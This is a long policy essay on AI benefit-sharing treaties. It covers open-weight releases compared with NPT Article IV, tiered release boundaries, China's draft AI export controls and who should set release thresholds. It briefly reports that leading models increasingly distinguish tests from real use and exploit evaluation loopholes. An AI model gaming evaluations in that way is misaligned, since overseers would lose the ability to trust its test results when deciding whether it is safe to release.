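Publishing a model's weights is a fuller exchange than any export licence would allow. Every state can download the same file, so the supplier doesn't discriminate between them. No official can refuse a state access, which addresses the Non-Aligned Movement's complaint that suppliers use safety as a "pretext" for refusal.

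The price of an open-weight model also matches the most generous promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article V dealt with peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for digging canals. It required states offering them to charge as little as possible and to exclude research and development costs. A ministry that downloads DeepSeek's model likewise pays nothing towards the cost of training it.

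The lawyer would add that a state can comply with a rule before accepting it. For example, a country that abolished the death penalty in 1990 and signed a treaty against it in 2000 was already complying when it signed.

A government meets the duty not to obstruct by leaving published weights alone. The duty to assist is ongoing, so a release made last year doesn't normally fulfil it this year.

Being unable to refuse anyone has drawbacks as well as benefits. Ford thought suppliers had to be able to refuse, because Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states to get weapons. If an AI agreement had a similar rule, publishing a model that could help design a weapon might break it. The release would also benefit states that had refused to join the agreement. The Non-Aligned Movement already complains that some nuclear powers supply states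 outside the nuclear treaty, and members of an AI agreement could object for the same reason.

### Whether a company's release counts as its state's

Private companies can carry out a state's promise. Ford's evidence that the United States was doing its part included 21 agreements that permitted exports of reactors and fuel to 45 parties. But the US government had negotiated those agreements, whereas no treaty called for Moonshot to publish Kimi K3.

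In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission set out when a state is responsible for a private company's conduct. The main cases are when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. These rules concern wrongful acts, so they apply here only by analogy.

China's claim to its companies' releases looks weak on the first condition, because the companies had commercial reasons to publish. Cheung and Wang quote Zheng Xiaolong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describing a system in which "the government sets the stage" and the market operates. By this description, the government encourages companies but does not direct them.

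China could meet the second condition simply by listing Kimi K3 as its contribution in an agreement. But taking credit for the model would expose China to political demands. For example, Malawi could reasonably ask China for help when fraudsters used the model against Malawians.

Attribution matters much less for the duty not to obstruct, since that duty covers the government's own conduct. Cheung and Wang note that even the cancelled US export rule did not restrict published weights, so to that extent it would have respected the duty.

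### Whether an earlier gift can pay for a later promise

Under English contract law, if someone repairs a neighbour's roof unasked and the neighbour later promises to pay, a court will usually not enforce the promise, because the work was done before the promise was made. Treaty law has no such rule, so states can bind themselves in return for something already done, or for nothing at all.

Treaties don't normally apply to acts before they came into force, but negotiators can agree otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that took effect in 2005, let countries count emission cuts made by approved projects from 2000 onwards towards their targets for 2008 to 2012. An AI agreement could similarly give credit for models released before it took effect.

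The obstacle is bargaining rather than law. In the earlier example, the supplier might describe its offer as a contribution of 110. But a state with enough computing power would gain only 20 by signing, because it would keep the other 90 even if it didn't sign.

A state might still sign out of gratitude, or because it expects future releases to depend on whether it signs. But in the second case it is signing in exchange for the future releases rather than the one already made.

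Publishing first and negotiating later has a nuclear precedent. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries released much reactor research that had been secret. States without nuclear weapons still insisted on Article IV when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated in the 1960s, so they evidently didn't think publication had settled what the nuclear powers owed them.

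### Whether weights without equipment amount to assistance

Article IV covers equipment, materials and information. Weights are information, so a release covers one of the three.

A supplier could use Ford's reading to argue that if no state can demand a particular kind of help, Malawi can't insist on servers, and information is enough. The wording of the second paragraph counts against this. After the duty to facilitate exchange, it states that parties able to do so "shall also" contribute to the technology's development in other countries, which suggests that a state can't meet the second duty merely by meeting the first.

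The practical objection is stronger. On the earlier estimate, the ministry would need about $72,000 a year to run DeepSeek's model on its own server, and it can't use the file it has received until it finds that money. A state with idle servers and trained engineers could fairly call the same file substantial help.

A senior engineer at Zhipu used this gap to defend open release. He told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's largest models changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. He is probably right about most people. But a government that relies on this argument can't easily claim that the weights alone are generous assistance to countries with hardly any servers.

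### Whether one release satisfies a continuing duty

The parties to the nuclear treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, so the duty to facilitate exchange has no end date. The ministry can likewise use its copy of a released model for as long as it likes, but whether that is enough depends on what the supplier owes. If the supplier owes a model that can summarise patient records, one good release might be enough for years. But a model that falls 14 points further behind the leaders each year soon stops satisfying a duty to let other countries share in progress.

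Naming a specific technology in the treaty wouldn't solve this. The promise in Article V was more precise than anything in Article IV, but no state ever received a nuclear explosion under it, and governments lost interest. A duty to share Kimi K3 could be equally useless in five years. It would be safer to define the duty by what the model must be able to do, and to review that definition regularly.

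A supplier could commit itself to future releases without a treaty. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public announcement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had shown that it intended to be bound. A supplier that publishes one model has not shown that it intends to be bound to publish the next.

### How each side could use the claim

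Suppose an agreement obliges a supplier to provide $100 million of AI help a year, and Malawi is due 1% of whatever the supplier pays in cash. The supplier values its published models at $60 million, counts that toward the obligation, and pays the remaining $40 million in cash. Malawi receives $400,000 instead of $1 million, and the models counted in place of the other $600,000 are ones it had already downloaded.

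Malawi could argue that it owes nothing for the published models beyond what the licences require, because it neither asked for them nor promised anything in return. It could then refuse to let inspectors examine a server that runs only open models, and accept inspection only of what the supplier newly provides. This is a good argument against owing something in return for models already released, but it doesn't count against duties that protect other people, such as prosecuting hackers, which Malawi might have good reason to accept whatever it had received.

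Negotiators could try to settle in the agreement's text whether a unilateral release counts. The UN climate convention of 1992 required rich countries to provide "new and additional" money, so that they couldn't relabel existing aid. Governments have argued ever since about what counts as new, but the phrase at least gives recipients a basis for objecting.

If only releases made after signature counted, a supplier with a model ready in March and a signing ceremony in September would do better to wait, and clinics would lose six months of use. The agreement could avoid this by crediting releases from the day talks began, as the Kyoto Protocol did for early emission cuts. It could also limit that credit to part of what the supplier owes, so that the supplier still has to provide some help as servers, training or money.

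### China's offers and the missing treaty right

No known AI treaty gives states a right to receive AI or obliges other states to provide it. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law where people use AI. Its parties agree to cooperate and exchange information, but not to supply models. Most proposals for future treaties also omit such a right. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing one of the most promising ways to attract signatories, but their list of treaty provisions consists of thresholds, audits, reporting and verification.

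The agreement behind WAICO, China's new AI organisation, comes closest in spirit to a duty to share peaceful technology. It aims to develop AI "to benefit all humanity", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and RCC lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its objectives. After China ratified the agreement in November, a foreign ministry spokesman promised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). These are aims and intentions, and none of the official summaries mentions a right that a member could invoke if China shared nothing with it.

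China therefore has no known treaty duty that its companies' releases could fulfil. It can still claim political credit for them, and many recipients will think it deserves some. The training places and weather-warning system that Xi promised count more clearly as assistance, because the government itself offered them and will have to keep providing them. But he made the promise in a speech, so a member that received nothing would have little recourse except China's wish to look dependable.

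Shen (2026) told the nuclear conference in May that the peaceful use of nuclear energy was an "inalienable right" of the treaty's parties (*Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*). A WAICO member could ask for more by proposing the same wording for AI. China might well hesitate to agree, because if it later stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, other members could accuse it of obstructing a right it had helped to establish.

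## Could a bargain leave weaker models open and negotiate access to stronger ones?

A government that stops its companies from publishing their strongest models can still let them publish weaker ones. Malawi's health ministry could then keep downloading models for its clinics, and would need to join an agreement only to get stronger ones. This arrangement, called tiered release, might keep most of the benefit of open weights and still leave suppliers something to offer in negotiations. Its success depends largely on where the boundary between the tiers lies and who can move it.

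### How the scheme would work

A bargain with two tiers might run like this:

1. A developer finishes a model and gives independent testers its weights. The testers fine-tune it and connect it to tools, as an attacker might, then measure how much harm that version could do.
2. They compare the result with an agreed boundary and assign the model to the lower or upper tier.
3. The developer may publish a lower-tier model for anyone to download.
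4. The supplier state keeps an upper-tier model's weights secure and offers member states access, on conditions such as screening users and reporting incidents.
5. A board reviews the boundary every six months. If it raises the boundary, developers may publish the models that now fall below it.

A model can move down to the open tier but never back up.

*Beyond the Binary*, first published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, proposes tiers of access based on a model's demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open. If a leading model exceeded the safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, vetted researchers could download it through an application process like the one UK Biobank uses for health data. Others could run it in a controlled environment, or sandbox, without getting its weights.

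These channels are meant for researchers, so a bargain would have to extend them to governments that run public services. Vetted downloads also become riskier as more organisations hold the weights. If 200 organisations each had a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% (1 − 0.995^200). Hosted access seems much safer for the stronger models.

Testing every model this thoroughly would be a waste. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how strong a model is relative to the best closed models. Models that exceed them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while those well below them would need only simple checks. A small team such as Uganda's Sunbird could therefore keep publishing its models without paying for months of testing.

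### Danger, computing power or time

Negotiators could define the boundary by a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, or how long ago the best models reached the same level.

| Boundary | Example of a rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Withhold a model that can carry out a long attack on a network, even if only after tampering | Concerns the harm itself | Tests are difficult and experts disagree |
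| Training compute | Withhold a model trained with 10^26 calculations or more | Developers know the figure in advance | A poor guide to danger, and it ages as training methods improve |
| Time since the frontier | Publish a model twelve months after the best models reached its level | The open tier keeps improving | Dangerous abilities come out on schedule, whether or not anyone has prepared |

Dangerous capability is the most relevant measure but the hardest to agree on. *Beyond the Binary* compares reports on biological misuse from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI still needed expert help to produce a biological threat, but they examined different kinds of AI and expressed very different levels of urgency. Companies also treat models of similar general capability differently. Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might carry a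 high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was dangerous.

A compute threshold is easier to apply, but it misses some very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion for each token. At six calculations per token for each parameter in use, it would reach 10^26 calculations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens. Better methods also weaken a fixed threshold. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model just under the threshold two years from now would match one that takes almost 4 × 10^26 calculations today.

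### A fixed cut-off and a moving one

Suppose one agreement lets developers publish any model that scores up to 155 on Epoch AI's index, while another lets them publish any model that scores no higher than the best model did twelve months earlier. The best model scored 167 in September 2026, and the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If that continues, the first limit will fall further behind the best model each year, while the second will stay about 14 points behind it.

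| | Best model | Open tier with a fixed cut-off | Points behind | Open tier with a twelve-month delay | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 167 | 155 | 12 | 153 | 14 |
| After one year | 181 | 155 | 26 | 167 | 14 |
| After two years | 195 | 155 | 40 | 181 | 14 |

The fixed cut-off is the more generous rule for less than two months. After that, users of open models fall further behind every year.

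A safety agreement shouldn't rely on the index alone, because the index measures general ability rather than danger. A model could score 170 and contain little information about viruses because its developer had filtered the training data, while one that scored 150 might be very good at breaking into networks.

Both rules would also start with a limit below the best open model people can already download, which scores about 161 if it is still four to six months behind. The fixed cut-off would permanently prevent developers from publishing anything better, while the delay would make them wait about seven months for the permitted score to rise from 153 to 161. Only a delay of about five months would avoid this pause, but it would give members of the agreement little that other states lacked.

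A danger threshold would work much like the fixed cut-off if dangerous abilities rose together with general ability. *Beyond the Binary* asks whether some models will eventually be too capable for any safe open tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them". Developers may be able to delay this by separating the two kinds of ability. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A clinic could then get a better model without making cyberattacks easier, provided the reduction survives fine-tuning, which is far from certain. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

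The best rule probably combines training compute, a delay and danger tests. Compute could determine which models need full tests, since developers know it before training starts. Models that pass could be released after the default delay, and a failed danger test could extend it. The ministry would then know roughly when to expect a better open model, and a dangerous one wouldn't be released just because a year had passed.

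### China's draft tiers

China has gone furthest towards turning tiers into law. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing, of Nankai University, made at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026:

- Developers would register basic, general-purpose open technology with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers would normally not open core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

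Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would cover weights that could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. The rule on computer flaws could prohibit publishing almost any good coding model, including ones that defenders use.

China's commerce ministry discussed both open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), the limits under discussion in July might apply only to future models or never take effect.

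A formal draft followed on 16 October, when China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with bans for some and licences for others. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, lists AI that generates malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure among the technologies that would be banned. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. This distinction is sensible because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities.

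ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) identifies three triggers, any one of which would require a licence for a large model: 10^26 training calculations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Akin considers the scope unsettled.

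A model could enter the top ten for its performance, training efficiency or usage. Since popularity doesn't make a model dangerous, the draft seems designed partly to protect valuable technology. ChinaTalk notes that China has recently used the same export catalogue to list technologies, such as rare-earth processing, where its dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

The draft would restrict open release less than it first appears. It exempts technology that is already public, and according to Xinhua, the Chinese ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI, approved more or less on filing. Foreign customers could also use restricted models through an API or app without an export licence. But a Chinese company would need a licence to install an unpublished restricted model on the Malawian ministry's server in Lilongwe. This is awkward for a ministry that wants to keep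 patient records in the country, because the rules make hosted access easier even though it is worse for privacy.

Members of WAICO, China's AI organisation, would get further help with exports needed for training and technology sharing. This comes close to an upper tier for members. The ministry hasn't said what the help would include, and it has named no safety duties for members in return. For now, the offer looks more like favourable treatment for partners than a bargain.

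The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the rules as a proposal. But companies already have to register covered exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba then unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. The draft rules may have influenced Alibaba, but the company had kept Qwen 3 Max closed long before the draft appeared.

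### Talks between the United States and China

A boundary that binds only the United States or only China would do little, because companies in the other country could publish what the first withheld. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) listed open-source risks among the subjects expected at talks in September. The two governments agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before travelling to the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a channel for reporting incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He did not list open weights. Shared tests would still be useful, since the countries can't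 agree on a danger threshold if they measure danger differently.

By July, according to Cheung and Wang, the debate in Washington had also moved towards a boundary based on nationality, either by banning open models from particular countries or by requiring labels that show where they come from. Such a rule could keep Kimi K3 out of American companies, but it would not help Malawi determine whether the model was safe.

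### Mistakes, upgrades and pressure

Testers will sometimes put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose they assess 100 models, 10 of which are too dangerous to publish. If their tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but also flag 10% of the harmless ones, developers would publish one dangerous model and withhold nine harmless ones. With a stricter pass mark, the tests might catch 99% of the dangerous models and flag 30% of the harmless ones. The expected number of dangerous releases would fall to 0.1, but developers would withhold 27 harmless models, perhaps including the one best at writing Chichewa.

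The stricter test may be justified despite its drawbacks, because the board can release a harmless model at the next review but can't withdraw a dangerous one once it is released. Even a strict test can miss dangers, though. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

A model can also become more capable after it has passed, through fine-tuning or better tools such as ARTEX, which directs cheap DeepSeek models through an entire network attack. If tools and fine-tuning together were worth 5 points on Epoch's index, an open tier 14 points behind the frontier would in practice be only 9 points, or less than eight months, behind. The board could allow for this by testing models with the best available tools and setting the boundary lower. It would also need to watch for people who use an upper-tier model's answers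 to train an open one.

Developers have good reasons to work around a boundary. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies could rush to release large models before the rules become final, or design new ones just below 2 trillion parameters. A fixed threshold may also become impractical. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so a threshold that covers four Chinese models today may soon cover most flagship releases.

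The greatest pressure on the boundary might come from outside the agreement. If a developer in a non-member state published a model above the boundary, withholding a similar one would prevent little extra harm, and members' companies would ask the board to let them publish too. A few such releases could raise the boundary a long way without anyone deciding that the stronger models were safe. Supplier states might instead try to keep harmless models in the upper tier, because they could charge for access or use it as leverage.

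### Whether both tiers are useful

The open tier has to be good enough for ordinary public services, and the upper tier has to be enough of an improvement that states will accept duties to get it. Both conditions can hold because a twelve-month delay might affect Malawi's clinics very little but matter a lot to its cyber agency.

A tiered bargain therefore gives suppliers most of their leverage over uses where the newest model matters, and little over routine ones. That seems fair, since helping a nurse with a patient record is a weak reason to require inspections. But a poor state with no strong need for the stronger models may not join.

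Lengthening the delay to two years would put the open tier 28 points behind, which would make membership more attractive by making everyone outside worse off, including states that couldn't afford to meet the conditions. Members would also lose, because if a supplier suspended access, the open model that a ministry keeps in reserve would be two years behind instead of about five months, as now. Agencies chosen for early access could prepare their defences during the delay, as in Commey's model, but the slowest would probably still not finish in time.

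To protect recipients, negotiators could list the tasks that recipients need the open tier to do, such as drafting safe clinical advice in 30 African languages, and review the list every year. If no open model could do these tasks, suppliers would have to publish a better one or pay to adapt an existing one. The boundary would still limit access to dangerous models, but suppliers couldn't use it to let the open tier fall below recipients' needs.

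### Who sets the boundary

Under China's draft, two Chinese ministries would decide. Malawi's government could have commented by email, fax or letter, like any member of the public, but it had no vote. Such decisions matter a lot to recipients. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty that Indian businesses face over future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use.

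*Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes lead in developing thresholds and tests, and align them through their international network. It also suggests learning from the scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who assess how advances in chemistry affect that treaty. These bodies could supply the expertise, but few recipient states have their own institute. Kenya was the only African country among the network's founding members in 2024.

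Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Malawi's officials know better than testers in London how well their own banks and police would cope. Recipients would also want different things. A country with many software firms might vote to publish more, while one losing a lot of money to fraud might vote to publish less.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offers a way to give both suppliers and recipients a say. Its fund, which helps developing countries comply, has a committee with equal numbers of members from developing and richer countries. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. An AI board could require the same vote before it raised the boundary for open release, because release is irreversible and recipients may bear much of the harm. Suppliers could lower the boundary alone in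 an emergency, but their decision would lapse after six months unless a majority of recipients renewed it.

Recipients could then stop suppliers from classifying harmless models as dangerous so they can sell access to them. The board would only permit release, so recipients still couldn't make a company publish a model. Malawi's vote would be worth much more if supplier states also promised that models cleared for the open tier would be released by a fixed date.
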